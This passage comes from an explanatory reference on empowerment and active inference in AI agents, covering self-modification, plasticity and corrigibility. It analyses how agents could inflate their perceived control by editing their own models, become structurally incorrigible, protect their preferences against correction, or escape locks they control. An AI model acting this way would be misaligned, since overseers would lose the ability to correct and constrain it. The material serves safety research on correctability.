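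Control does become necessary if the agent has to do something before it can see. Csaky models sensing and acting as passing through "bridge interfaces", each with two sides. The agent owns one side, such as the direction of a camera or the wording of a query. The world owns the other, such as whether anything blocks the view or whether the agent has permission to open a file. Csaky calls the conditions on the world's side the channel state. Interface empowerment is the agent's control over that state:

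```
Emp_C(x) = log₂ (number of channel states the agent can reach by step T, starting from x)
```

Everything the agent doesn't know about the world goes into a single variable Z, which includes the initial state, the laws and any random events still to come. Given Z and the agent's choices, the future is fixed. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

1. By choosing suitable actions and settings over a long enough horizon, the agent could reduce its uncertainty about Z to any level above zero.
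2. Every way of reducing that uncertainty towards zero passes through a particular set of channel states, from which sufficiently informative observations are possible. Outside this set, some fixed amount of uncertainty always remains.
3. If the agent doesn't steer the channel state, it stays outside this set.

Under these conditions, an agent can bring the uncertainty about Z towards zero only if its interface empowerment is greater than zero. If interface empowerment were zero, the agent's actions could not change the channel state, so it would remain outside the informative set and some uncertainty would remain.

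For example, suppose the only unknown is the colour of a painting behind a closed door. If nobody else opens the door, the agent must be able to open it to learn the colour. If a caretaker opens the door every morning, the third assumption fails, and the agent can learn the colour without any control over the door.

The paper is a working draft, and Csaky used a language model to draft candidate proofs for it. This proof has a gap because it measures interface empowerment at the final step, although the agent may have seen what it needed earlier. If the door always swings shut by the end, the agent has no control over the door's final position, even though it opened the door and looked inside. The conclusion should therefore be that the agent has interface empowerment at some step up to the horizon. Even with this correction, the theorem requires only enough control to reach the informative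 state, which could be control over one door.

Csaky also tests cases where reaching that state takes a separate action. In one benchmark, four bits are hidden, and the agent must first open a channel and then observe them. Opening the channel reveals nothing, so an agent that minimises one-step expected free energy has no reason to prefer it. Csaky's one-step agent had to guess among 16 possibilities and succeeded 6.2% of the time. Another agent, which Csaky designed to value access to informative states, succeeded every time. Csaky accepts that an active inference agent with the right model and a longer horizon could do as well in some cases. The T-maze agent also looked only one step ahead, but it found the cue because the cue was one step away.

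An empowerment drive did no better in another of Csaky's benchmarks. The agent could inspect the same four hidden bits or set eight bits unrelated to the task. It chose to set the eight bits, which offered more control, and again succeeded only 6.2% of the time. Salge and colleagues had anticipated this kind of behaviour. An agent with high empowerment is doing well by its own measure even if it knows little about its surroundings, so they regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

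## How can pursuing empowerment lead an agent to change its own model?

In the experiments so far, agents used empowerment to choose actions, and calculated it with a model they either had from the start or learned from what they observed. Kiefer remarks that empowerment can guide the "evolution or selection" of the model as well as the choice of actions once the model is fixed.

Empowerment depends on the channel from actions to observations, so it changes whenever the channel does. In the 2005 work that Kiefer cites on this point, the channel is the real link between an agent's body and its surroundings, and improving the channel means improving the body. An agent that calculates empowerment from its own beliefs can get a higher value more easily, by changing those beliefs.

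An agent's calculated empowerment can rise in four ways:

| How the number rises | What changes | Effect on the agent's real control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns from everything it observes | Its beliefs, for better or worse | It can make better use of the control it has |
| It keeps only the updates that raise the number | Its beliefs, only upwards | None |
| It edits its model's parameters | Its beliefs, to any value | None |
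| It changes its sensors, its actuators or the observations it tells apart | The channel itself | Sometimes a real gain, sometimes only more to count |

The lever calculations in this section are this reference's own illustrations, not published results.

### Learning from all the evidence

Jung and colleagues' pole-balancing agent learned this way, so its empowerment values became more accurate, whether they rose or fell.

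A more recent system separates the role of empowerment from the role of the data. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, designed it for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a task from rewards. It works in four steps:

1. It collects data and trains a neural network to predict the next state, by making the recorded transitions as probable as possible.
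2. It learns a causal mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks which variables and actions influence which others.
3. It keeps the network fixed and trains an exploration policy to seek situations where the model with the mask shows more empowerment than the model without it. In practice, the policy favours actions for which the two models make the most different predictions.
4. It uses the new data to revise the mask, then goes back to step 3.

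The system uses empowerment to choose which data to gather, but it learns the mask only by fitting those data (with a penalty on the number of links in one version). Actions for which two models predict different results also make good experiments, because the result will count against at least one of the models. Cao and colleagues tried three ways of learning the mask in six environments. They report that the system recovered causal structure more accurately and needed less data than other methods that learn causal models.

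People may explore in a similar way. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports a first set of experiments in which children and adults, when intervening to learn about causes, were sensitive to how controllable and how variable the outcomes were.

### Keeping only the good news

Suppose a lever has an "up" button and a "down" button, and the agent thinks the buttons are equally likely to be connected or disconnected. If they are connected, the lever always goes to the position the agent pressed. If they are disconnected, the lever is equally likely to end up in either position, whichever button the agent pressed. The agent therefore expects the lever's position to match the button three times in four, so its subjective empowerment is 1 − H(0.25), or 0.189 bits.

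If someone then tells the agent the truth, its empowerment will become either 1 bit or 0, which averages 0.5.

Suppose the agent accepts an update only if the update raises its estimated empowerment. After good news, the estimate rises to 1 bit, as it would for any other agent. After bad news, it stays at 0.189 bits, although the agent's real empowerment is 0. The estimate averages 0.594 bits instead of 0.5, so the rule looks like an improvement to anyone who checks only the estimate.

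The error grows if the agent tests the lever by pressing the buttons. Each correct response doubles the odds that the lever is connected. An agent that accepts all the evidence learns from the first incorrect response that the lever is disconnected, but an agent that discards unfavourable updates ignores that response. A disconnected lever responds correctly half the time by chance, so after ten presses the agent will typically have counted five successes. It then puts the odds of a connection at 32 to 1 and its empowerment at 0.89 bits. With a connected lever, it would have reached the same odds after five presses. The agent becomes confident in both cases, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether the lever works.

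This can happen even if the agent doesn't set out to deceive itself. A training program would have the same effect if it saved a new version of the model only when subjective empowerment increased.

### Editing the model directly

An agent with access to its own parameters could change its model without evidence. For example, the noisy lever from earlier does the opposite of what the agent pressed one time in five, but the agent could change the failure rate in its model from 20% to 1%.

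| Failure rate in the model | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment | Expected log evidence per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits | −0.72 bits |
| 1% | 0.919 bits | 0.278 bits | −1.34 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | Minus infinity |

The lever still fails as often as before, so objective empowerment doesn't change. The last column is the average log probability that the model assigns to what the lever does. Changing the modeled failure rate to 1% lowers the log evidence by about 0.62 bits per press. If the lever fails twice in ten presses, that result is about 73 times more probable under the true failure rate than under the edited rate.

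If nothing limits the editing, the agent has no reason to stop at 1%, because each percentage point it takes off the rate raises subjective empowerment by more than the one before. Lowering the rate from 20% to 19% adds only 0.02 bits, while lowering it from 1% to 0% adds 0.08 bits.

#### Certainty as the endpoint

The same thing happens with any finite transition table, meaning a table that gives the probability of each observation after each action. If the agent may change the table freely and wants only to maximise empowerment, there is always a best table made up entirely of zeros and ones. The argument uses convexity again:

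1. Every table is a weighted average of tables in which each action has a single certain outcome. The sticky lever, whose "up" button works half the time, is an even mixture of a lever that "up" always raises and one that never moves.
2. The capacity of an average table is at most the average of the capacities. For the sticky lever, that means 0.322 bits compared with an average of 0.5.
3. An average can't exceed its largest member. At least one of the tables with certain outcomes therefore has as much empowerment as the original, and here it is the lever that always works, with 1 bit.

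Among the tables in which each action leads to one observation with certainty, empowerment is highest when the actions lead to as many different observations as possible. It then equals the logarithm of the number of actions or the number of observations, whichever is smaller.

Other tables can give the same empowerment as these. If there are more observations than actions, one action may lead randomly to several observations without reducing empowerment, as long as no other action leads to them. The agent may also become certain of something false. If it starts out believing that the noisy lever fails 60% of the time, small changes that increase empowerment will lead it to believe that the lever fails 100% of the time. A lever that always fails is perfectly reversed, so it also has 1 bit of empowerment.

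#### Which model judges the edit

Whether an agent would choose to edit its model depends on how it predicts the result. Suppose editing is one more action, and the agent judges it with the model it has now. It then predicts that the lever will still fail one time in five, whatever failure rate it writes into the model. Its predicted control is still 0.278 bits, so it expects no gain from editing.

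If the agent instead predicts what its empowerment calculation will return after the edit, it gets 0.919 bits, so a greedy agent makes the edit. The usual greedy rule compares the empowerment of the states that each action leads to, but it doesn't determine which calculation to use when the model is itself part of the state.

A model can also come to overestimate the agent's control without any such choice. If a designer trains a whole neural network on the sum of empowerment and predictive accuracy, training will adjust the predictions as well as the behaviour, and can raise the total by making the world look more controllable than it is. Cao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the predictive network fixed while they train the exploration policy.

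### What model evidence can prevent

In active inference, an agent's model has to account for what the agent observes. Kiefer considers an apparent conflict between active inference and empowerment, since empowerment favours varied observations while maximising model evidence favours unsurprising ones. Kiefer argues that the conflict disappears because the generative model usually stays fixed while the agent forms its beliefs, and limits what those beliefs can be.

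This answer covers beliefs about the current state but not changes to the model. Kiefer accepts that a model's structure can also change, usually more slowly, and treats such changes as Bayesian model selection, which picks the model that made the data most probable. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes structure learning as a search for the model with the highest evidence. It splits log evidence into accuracy minus complexity, the two terms in variational free energy.

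Complexity does not protect against the edited lever model, because it grows only when the agent's beliefs change. An agent that is certain the failure rate is 1% will never revise that belief, so the parameter adds nothing to complexity, and only accuracy can penalize the edit.

If the agent keeps pressing the buttons and counts every result, the edit's loss of accuracy outweighs its gain in empowerment. The edit lowers log evidence by 0.62 bits per press, while the gain in empowerment stays at 0.64 bits, so the loss is larger from the second press on. A single failure rules out a model that gave failure a probability of zero.

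The lever fails in exactly one press out of five. An agent that scored models by evidence alone would choose this observed failure rate. To see how far a mixed objective can move the agent from that rate, suppose it chooses the failure rate that maximises the sum of its subjective empowerment and its log evidence, both in bits.

| Presses so far | Failures | Rate the agent chooses | Subjective empowerment |
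|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% (or 100%) | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.38 bits |
| 10 | 2 | 17.8% | 0.33 bits |
| 100 | 20 | 19.8% | 0.28 bits |

The distortion is largest when the agent has little data, and it has almost disappeared after 100 presses of a single lever. It is more of a concern in a large model, where many parameters describe situations that the agent has seen only once or twice. A larger weight on empowerment would make the distortion last longer.

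#### Evidence that never arrives

Evidence against a wrong model builds up only if the agent tests the part that is wrong, and pursuing empowerment gives it no reason to do so. An agent with the edited model can stand next to the lever, calculate its empowerment as 0.919 bits and never press a button. Both failure rates then fit its observations equally well, so model evidence can't separate them.

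An active inference agent also values information, including information about its model's parameters, so it would normally have a reason to press. But how much it expects to learn depends on how uncertain it is. An agent already certain of the 1% rate expects to learn nothing about it, so the edit removes the curiosity that would have led the agent to discover that the rate is wrong.

An agent can also improve the match between its model and its observations by acting. In active inference, as Da Costa and colleagues describe it, behaviour maximises the evidence for the agent's model, which includes its preferences. An agent that expects a lever to be reliable might repair it, which would make the belief true and raise the agent's objective empowerment. It might also avoid situations where the lever matters. Both would reduce its surprise.

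#### Evidence the model expects

Some methods also favour a model before the data arrive because of what it predicts about its own future observations. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) gives candidate models a prior probability based on expected free energy, which in that setting reduces to a mutual information constrained by the outcomes the agent prefers. The paper tests the method on tasks that include recognising images of handwritten digits and learning the dynamics of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

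Empowerment specifically links actions to later observations, so a mutual information of this kind isn't necessarily empowerment. If a designer used empowerment, the effect would be the one in the last table. Bayesian model comparison adds the log of a model's prior probability to its log evidence, so a prior that doubles with each bit of empowerment would add the model's empowerment to its log evidence. The prior would matter early on, and its influence would fade as results came in.

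The fading depends on the score still including the received evidence. If a designer compared models only by the control they predict, the comparison would favour the tables of zeros and ones, and no amount of data would correct this.

### Changing the body, the tools and the observations

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing the channel itself. This doesn't require a false model, and it was the first way researchers used empowerment to select something other than actions.

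Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to evolve sensors. Their simulated agent lived on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, and it could stay still or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor consisted of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body, and output only which detector had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors at random and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment after subtracting a small penalty for each detector. They ran the algorithm at least ten times for each starting position, with 1,000 generations per run.

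The best layout depended on how far the agent lived from the source. Up to 11 cells away, the detectors formed a compact cluster that recorded roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they formed an arc that recorded only the direction of the source. Arcs had already appeared in populations nearer the source, but they scored lower there. Klyubin and colleagues had not programmed in either layout.

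In earlier work they had instead evolved the agent's movements for a fixed sensor, and many different sets of movements did equally well. They explain that an agent can choose its actions freely and so make up for differences between the sets, whereas a sensor can extract only what the environment offers. They expect that the energy and mechanical demands of real limbs would narrow the choice of movements.

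These gains were real because the researchers calculated empowerment from the simulated world, not from the agent's beliefs about it. A sensor could score well only if the agent's movements affected its readings. The experiment didn't test whether the sensors helped an agent survive.

Salge and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that natural evolution increases the empowerment of organisms. Sensors and actuators cost energy, so evolution should remove those that do little for control, as when fish that live in permanent darkness lose their sight. Salge and colleagues don't claim to have established this, but suggest evolving simulated agents for some other goal and checking whether their empowerment rises anyway.

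#### Tools

A tool changes the channel without changing the body. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) use active inference to describe how people come to rely on machines such as cranes, cars and robots. A machine can greatly increase what its user can control, but only if the user has an internal model of how it responds. Once drivers have such a model, they can think about getting to a city instead of about handling the car.

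Changing the model is necessary here, because someone who doesn't know what a crane's levers do can't use them to control it. The change is a mistake only if the person comes to believe the machine can do more than it can. Schoeller and colleagues discuss both people who don't trust a system enough to use it and people who rely on it too much. Over-reliance corresponds to subjective empowerment exceeding objective empowerment. They suggest that a user's boredom or surprise could reveal too little or too much reliance. Their paper is a theoretical review, so this is a proposal rather than a finding.

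#### Telling more observations apart

An agent can also raise its empowerment by counting more observations as different. Suppose the noisy lever's panel has a new light that shows which button the agent pressed last. If the agent counts the light as part of its observation, it can always tell the two buttons' results apart, and its empowerment rises from 0.278 bits to 1 bit even though the lever is no more reliable.

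Model evidence doesn't reveal a problem here because the agent has no false beliefs. It predicts the light perfectly and the lever as well as possible, so its log evidence per press is still −0.72 bits. Objective empowerment also rises to 1 bit, since the agent does control the light.

The 24 observations in the standard T-maze had the same effect, because one part of each observation showed where the agent had gone. Comparing the evidence for models with different observations wouldn't help, because the models would be predicting different data, and an agent that ignored the lever would never be surprised by it.

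Someone therefore has to decide on other grounds which observations matter. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, which would solve the problem in this case. If the agent cares about the lever but not the light, its empowerment goes back to 0.278 bits.

### Selecting a model for its empowerment

The closest published case to choosing a model by its empowerment is an experiment that Klyubin and colleagues ran on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot lay on a desk, and its only action was to tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds. After each tilt, an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. After every 200 actions, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. The experiment lasted 1,000 actions.

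The effect of a tilt on the sensor depended on whether the book was there, so an agent with that information would have more empowerment than one without it. The researchers didn't give the robot this information. They gave it a memory with two states, which changed according to the latest action and sensor reading, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the update rule that gave the highest average empowerment.

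They repeated the search, sorting the tilts and readings into different numbers of bins. Where knowing about the book made a clear difference, the best memories usually gave almost as much empowerment as direct knowledge of the book. These memories tracked the book even though the search used only the robot's own data.

Salge and colleagues generalize this idea by defining the best context for an agent as the simplest one that gives it as much empowerment, on average, as knowing the full state of the world. Such a context leaves out every distinction that doesn't affect what the agent's actions do.

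In the AIBO experiment, empowerment determined what the memory tracked, while the recorded frequencies determined how tilts affected the sensor in each memory state. The search therefore could not simply assign the robot more control, but coincidences in a small sample could still make its control look greater. The theory assumes that the memory state is independent of the robot's next random action, but in a short recording the two can appear linked. Klyubin and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for any apparent link.

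This kind of problem can be serious even when no one has edited anything and every recorded result is genuine. Suppose an agent tests a disconnected lever by pressing each button twice, then uses the observed frequencies as its model. One time in eight, the results will look like perfect control, and the agent will calculate 1 bit of empowerment. If it tests ten disconnected levers, there is a 74% chance that at least one will look perfect, and an agent that selects for empowerment will choose it.

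A limited search for this reference found no experiment in which an agent edits its own model's parameters to raise its empowerment, though one may exist. The AIBO study is only a partial case, because the researchers, rather than the robot, ran the selection afterwards on recorded data. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* may be another, since its title describes using empowerment to prioritize visual information. The T-maze experiment by Wilson and colleagues could not have revealed self-editing, because they fixed the agent's beliefs about its actions at the true values.

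## Does pursuing empowerment make an agent harder to correct?

Correcting an agent depends on its plasticity, which is the influence of its observations on its later actions. Empowerment is influence in the opposite direction, from actions to later observations. A person's correction usually reaches the agent as an observation, and it works only if it changes what the agent does next. An agent that has made itself certain its lever never fails, for example, will ignore a person who says the lever can fail.

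### Two directions of influence

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues measure both directions with one formula. Ordinary directed information needs two sequences that start together and have the same length. Their generalised directed information allows any two windows of time, so a researcher could ask how much last week's observations influenced today's actions:

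```
I(X_a:b → Y_c:d) = Σ I( X_a … X_min(b,i) ; Y_i | X_1 … X_a−1 , Y_1 … Y_i−1 )
                   for i from max(a,c) to d
```

Each term measures how much the X window so far reduces uncertainty about one symbol, Y_i, given all earlier Y symbols and all X symbols from before the window. Conditioning on this earlier history controls for common causes in it. For example, if X₁ determined both X₃ and Y₄, the measure would not attribute Y₄ to X₃.

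An agent's empowerment is the largest value over all possible agents when X is actions and Y is observations. The agent's plasticity is the largest value over a set of environments when these roles are reversed, and each term then counts only observations that arrived before the action.

The two directions add up exactly. Abel and colleagues prove a conservation law, which holds for any pair of windows once the earlier history is given:

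```
information shared by actions and observations
    = influence of actions on observations + influence of observations on actions
```

The proof adds one symbol at a time. Each new action adds the information it shares with earlier observations, and each new observation adds the information it shares with earlier actions. The sum is all the information the two records share.

They also point out that agents and environments are the same kind of mathematical object. An agent turns a history into a next action, and an environment turns a history into a next observation, either possibly with some randomness. Swapping the names therefore turns an agent's plasticity into its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's whole environment, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

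A human supervisor is usually only part of an agent's environment, so the agent's plasticity includes the influence of things like weather and sensor noise as well as the supervisor's. People cannot correct an agent with zero potential plasticity by showing or telling it something, but they could still rewrite its program. An agent with high plasticity may be responding to things other than its supervisor.

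### The bound on the sum

Two records can't share more information than either of them contains. For one particular agent in one particular environment, over the same two windows, the conservation law therefore gives

```
empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of
    (number of actions) × log₂(possible actions)
    (number of observations) × log₂(possible observations)
```

(The printed theorem gives the numbers of symbols as b − a and d − c, which are each one too small because the windows include their endpoints.) Abel and colleagues show that plasticity alone can reach the limit when the environment emits random symbols and the agent copies each one back. By symmetry, empowerment alone can also reach it. In either case, the other quantity is zero.

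Suppose a supervisor tosses a coin and signals "up" or "down". The agent then sets a switch, and a lamp shows the switch's position. The agent takes one action with two options, so the bound is 1 bit.

| Agent | Plasticity | Influence it exercises | Sum | Influence available to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal and tosses its own coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always copies the signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
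| Matches the signal three times in four | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Always chooses "up" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row has a zero because the obedient agent's action adds no information about the lamp once the signal is known. The lamp still follows the switch, but anyone who has seen the signal already knows what the agent will do.

The last column shows empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, the maximum over everything the agent could do, and it is 1 bit in every row. The theorem applies to a fixed agent, so it limits only the influence that this agent exercises. An agent can obey perfectly and still have all of its empowerment in the original sense.

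The greedy agents described earlier choose their actions deterministically from what they observe, except when breaking ties, so the influence they exercise is zero for the same reason as in the second row. The theorem allows them to be as plastic as any agent can be, so it doesn't show that pursuing empowerment makes an agent harder to correct.

Even for exercised influence, an agent can have some of both quantities, as long as they aren't both at their maximum. An agent with two switches could use one to copy its supervisor and set the other freely, which would give it 1 bit of each quantity. For a robot that chooses among 1,000 commands at each of 100 steps, and has at least as many possible observations at each step, the limit is about 997 bits. Obeying a yes-or-no stop signal uses at most one of them. Abel and colleagues add that the trade-off applies only within matching time windows,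 so an agent could alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

#### Where the agent chooses to be

An empowerment drive could still reduce plasticity through the agent's choice of surroundings. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and coin tosses control the light. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, and in the last it always works. A mouse seeking empowerment would go to the last room, where it has the most control over the light and the least to learn from it. Under the rules as written, its control there is only 0.32 bits, because a coin toss still sets the light whenever the mouse doesn't use the lever. If a supervisor sent instructions through the light in the first room, the mouse would miss them.

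#### Correction that scores zero

Plasticity can also be zero when correction works. Suppose a supervisor says "stop" whenever the agent presses a red button, and the agent always stops. The agent's own action determines the signal, so the signal adds no information beyond the action, and the measured plasticity is 0. Abel and colleagues note that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, and suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's beliefs or memory instead. Another option is to take the maximum plasticity over several environments, which would show whether the agent would also obey a supervisor who gave different orders.

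### Computing the most plastic policy

Until recently, researchers had methods for maximising empowerment but none for maximising plasticity in this sense. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup derive one for agents that can see the full state:

```
V(s,a) = max over π of E[ log₂( π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a) ) + γ V(s′,a′) ]
```

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the agent's next action. The policy π may depend on s, a and s′, and q gives the probability of a′ before s′ is known. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the new state and the next action. The rest is the discounted value of later steps.

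Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates converge on a single solution, because each round reduces the largest difference between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. They also prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy. The agent can't choose its response to each new state separately, because all the responses affect q, so Lucas and Precup use dynamic programming to search the combinations of responses.

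A planner can therefore find the most plastic policy in a small world with known dynamics. In a test with two states and two actions, this policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment here again means the influence the agent actually exercises, which is zero for any policy that chooses actions deterministically from the observed states.

In a larger grid, the agent could enter a room where its moves worked or one where every move took it to a random place, and it headed for the random room. Noise thus determines what the most plastic agent does, which doesn't help a supervisor correct it. A designer who wants a correctable agent needs it to respond to particular signals rather than to as many as possible.

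Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary and report that policies with the same value under their equation could differ in total plasticity. They suggest combining their approach with methods for empowerment so that an agent could balance plasticity and empowerment.

### When self-improvement damages learning

Plasticity describes how a given agent responds, but an agent that can modify itself may also change how it will respond in future. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that changes which improve an agent's performance can destroy the conditions it needs for later learning.

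Their central result is that learning is still guaranteed to generalise, whatever the data look like, only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could turn itself into. Capacity here has its statistical meaning, which is how many different patterns a family of models could fit, and is unrelated to channel capacity.

Suppose a supervisor labels 20 of an agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. There are about a million possible sets of labels. A model that can fit only a few of these sets has to learn a rule that also applies to new cases, whereas a model flexible enough to fit any of them can memorise the 20 labels without changing the rest of its behaviour.

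Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply this to correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent teachable if it can still absorb new human information after any self-modification its controls permit. An agent might lose this ability by removing concepts it would need to understand a correction, by giving feedback less weight when it learns, or by rejecting edits that would make it easier to correct. It could do any of these without resisting anyone and still pass tests of its current behaviour. Wang and colleagues call the result structural incorrigibility.

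The experiment is only a small illustration. One classifier was trained up to a set limit and another well past it, and both then received the same corrective training.

| | Stopped at the limit | Trained past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gap between test loss and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

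The differences are in the predicted direction, but the difference for correction is much smaller than the spread, and correction barely helped either classifier. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become less teachable.

Pursuing empowerment could make an agent easier or harder to correct. Knowledge raises expected empowerment, so the agent has a reason to keep learning about anything that affects its control. But it has this reason to keep learning what people want only if their wishes affect its options. If it scores edits to itself by the subjective empowerment they produce, it may also make itself too certain to learn, as in the edited lever example.

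Wang and colleagues propose two gates. The agent may adopt an edit only if it preserves or improves both the agent's performance and its teachability. To measure teachability, an auditor could give the agent a fixed batch of corrections and see how far its behaviour shifts, including on new cases. The agent must not be able to rewrite the gates, or it could optimise them too.

### A brake on self-modification

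Buteau (2026) is more hopeful about active inference agents. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* concludes that minimising expected free energy already discourages such an agent from changing itself drastically, because it can't predict what it would become.

Buteau treats the agent's own model as part of the hidden state. Editing the model is then an action like any other, and the agent scores it with expected free energy. The edit can raise that score, which makes it less attractive, in two ways:

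- **Ambiguity.** Simulating its successor exactly would cost the agent too much, so it works with a spread of guesses. Its uncertainty about what the successor will observe grows at least with the square of the change in A, the part of the model that links states to observations.
- **Risk.** A successor with different preferences, for example, would follow a different policy. The agent judges the predicted results by its present preferences, so they look worse. This cost grows at least with the square of the change in the whole model.

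The size of a change is its Fisher–Rao distance, which grows as the old and new probabilities become easier to tell apart. If an agent plans ten equal changes to A in the same direction, the lower bounds on ambiguity add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385 times the bound for a single change.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent uses expected free energy to judge self-modification too, including how much effort to spend on predicting its successor.
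2. It can't afford to simulate the successor exactly.
3. A larger change to the model always produces at least a proportionally larger change in policy, except at isolated points.
4. The parts of the model that change make a difference to what the agent will observe.

The brake preserves whatever preferences the agent starts with, good or bad. Buteau accepts that initial alignment is essential, and that the brake also resists changes towards better alignment. People would have to correct a misaligned agent from outside. The risk part of the brake weakens if the agent is "desperate", meaning it expects not to reach its preferred outcomes. In simulation, such an agent could reduce its risk through self-modification by 100 to 400 times as much as one that wasn't desperate.

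Goal preservation of this kind isn't unique to active inference. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that meets this condition also protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one.

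Buteau tested the size of the predicted costs in small models with 3 to 12 hidden states, but did not test whether an agent would avoid the costly changes. Buteau's web page for *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* lists the paper as accepted after peer review for the AGI-26 conference, so early descriptions of it as unreviewed appear to be out of date.

#### Is uncertainty about the successor a cost?

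A more basic problem with the ambiguity argument is that ambiguity doesn't include uncertainty about the hidden state. Buteau makes the successor part of that state, so uncertainty about the successor should count as possible information gain rather than ambiguity, and possible information gain makes a policy more attractive.

Suppose an agent knows that a lamp is on and has no preference between seeing "bright" and "dark". It can edit its perception, but it can't tell whether its successor will see the lamp correctly or in reverse. If it leaves itself alone, it is certain to see "bright", so its risk and its expected free energy are both 1 bit. If it makes the edit, both observations are equally likely and the risk is 0. Buteau's method adds 1 bit for uncertainty about the successor, so the two options tie. The standard formula adds nothing, so the edit scores lower, at 0, and the agent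 makes it out of curiosity. Under that formula, the agent would refuse the edit only if it preferred "bright" over "dark" by more than 80% to 20%.

Buteau says that an agent learns less from imagined outcomes than from real ones, but the observations after an edit would be real. The risk argument is therefore the stronger of the two, and it depends on what the agent prefers.

#### Edits that cost nothing

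The brake also misses the kind of change that most concerns Wang and colleagues. Buteau measures changes only in the four parts of the model, A to D. An agent that stopped learning but kept all four as they were would have moved a distance of zero, so the formula would add no penalty, even though nobody could teach that agent anything afterwards. An active inference agent that values information about its parameters would have a separate reason to keep learning, but only while it still expected to learn something.

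### Would an empowerment term weaken the brake?

Buteau doesn't consider an agent that also values empowerment. Suppose a designer subtracts w times the agent's empowerment from its expected free energy. A self-modification of size d costs about Cd², if the cost is close to Buteau's lower bound, and raises predicted empowerment by about gd. The agent then benefits whenever

```
w g d > C d²,   which means   d < w g / C
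```

For small enough changes, the gain always exceeds the penalty. The agent could also make a large change through many small edits. If it judges each edit using its current model, the total penalty for 100 edits of size 0.01 is only a hundredth of the penalty for one edit of size 1. Buteau's accumulating penalty applies when the original agent evaluates the whole sequence in advance, which a greedy agent doesn't do.

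This calculation assumes that the agent expects the edit to increase its empowerment. If the agent judges the edit with its present model, it expects to gain nothing from making the lever look more reliable, so the brake is as strong as before. A new arm or a better sensor could still bring a real gain.

Empowerment can also add to an agent's resistance to being edited. Suppose the agent in the lamp example can switch the lamp on and off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment while it sees correctly. If its successor after the edit is equally likely to see correctly or in reverse, the agent can't predict what it will see after either action, so its predicted one-step empowerment falls to 0. An empowerment term would then discourage the edit, even though curiosity favours it.

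An empowerment term therefore makes an agent less resistant to changes that it expects will give it more control, and more resistant to changes with unpredictable effects. The first effect is more worrying, because designers and agents will mostly consider edits that they expect to bring some improvement.

### Should governance move from limits to preferences?

Wilson and colleagues argue from their T-maze that the way to govern an agent depends on how empowered it is. In their view, agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, and agents with an intermediate amount respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences. They argue that highly empowered agents need governance that works through the agents' own model and preferences rather than through external limits.

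The first claim follows partly from the definition. If all of an agent's actions have the same effect, changing its preferences can't change what happens. But Wilson and colleagues measured only empowerment, in bits. They didn't apply any controls to the agents, so they have no data on how agents with different levels of empowerment respond to controls.

The paper's maze also suggests that empowerment is a poor guide to which controls will work. The agent's empowerment rises at the cue and falls to zero in the trap, so the proposal would require a different kind of governance after each move. Yet a wall across both arms would stop the agent just as well after the cue as at the start. It would do so by reducing the agent's empowerment, as external limits normally do.

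External limits become unreliable if the agent can remove them, which depends on its control over those limits rather than its total empowerment. An agent whose only choice is whether to open its lock has just 1 bit of empowerment, yet it can escape. Giving an agent hundreds of harmless switches would raise its empowerment without making it any harder to lock in.

Shaping an agent's preferences also requires them to stay open to influence. In the maze, the researchers set them by hand. A more capable agent might protect its preferences, as in Buteau's risk argument, or lose the ability to learn new ones, as Wang and colleagues fear. Wang and colleagues therefore want self-modifying agents to remain subject to at least one external limit, a gate they can't alter.

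Researchers could test the proposal by giving agents different amounts of empowerment, then blocking a route in some trials and changing the agents' preferences in others. They would also need to separately vary whether the agents can remove the block. If Wilson and colleagues are right, the block should become less effective as empowerment rises, even for agents that can't remove it.

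## Does an empowerment drive amount to power-seeking?

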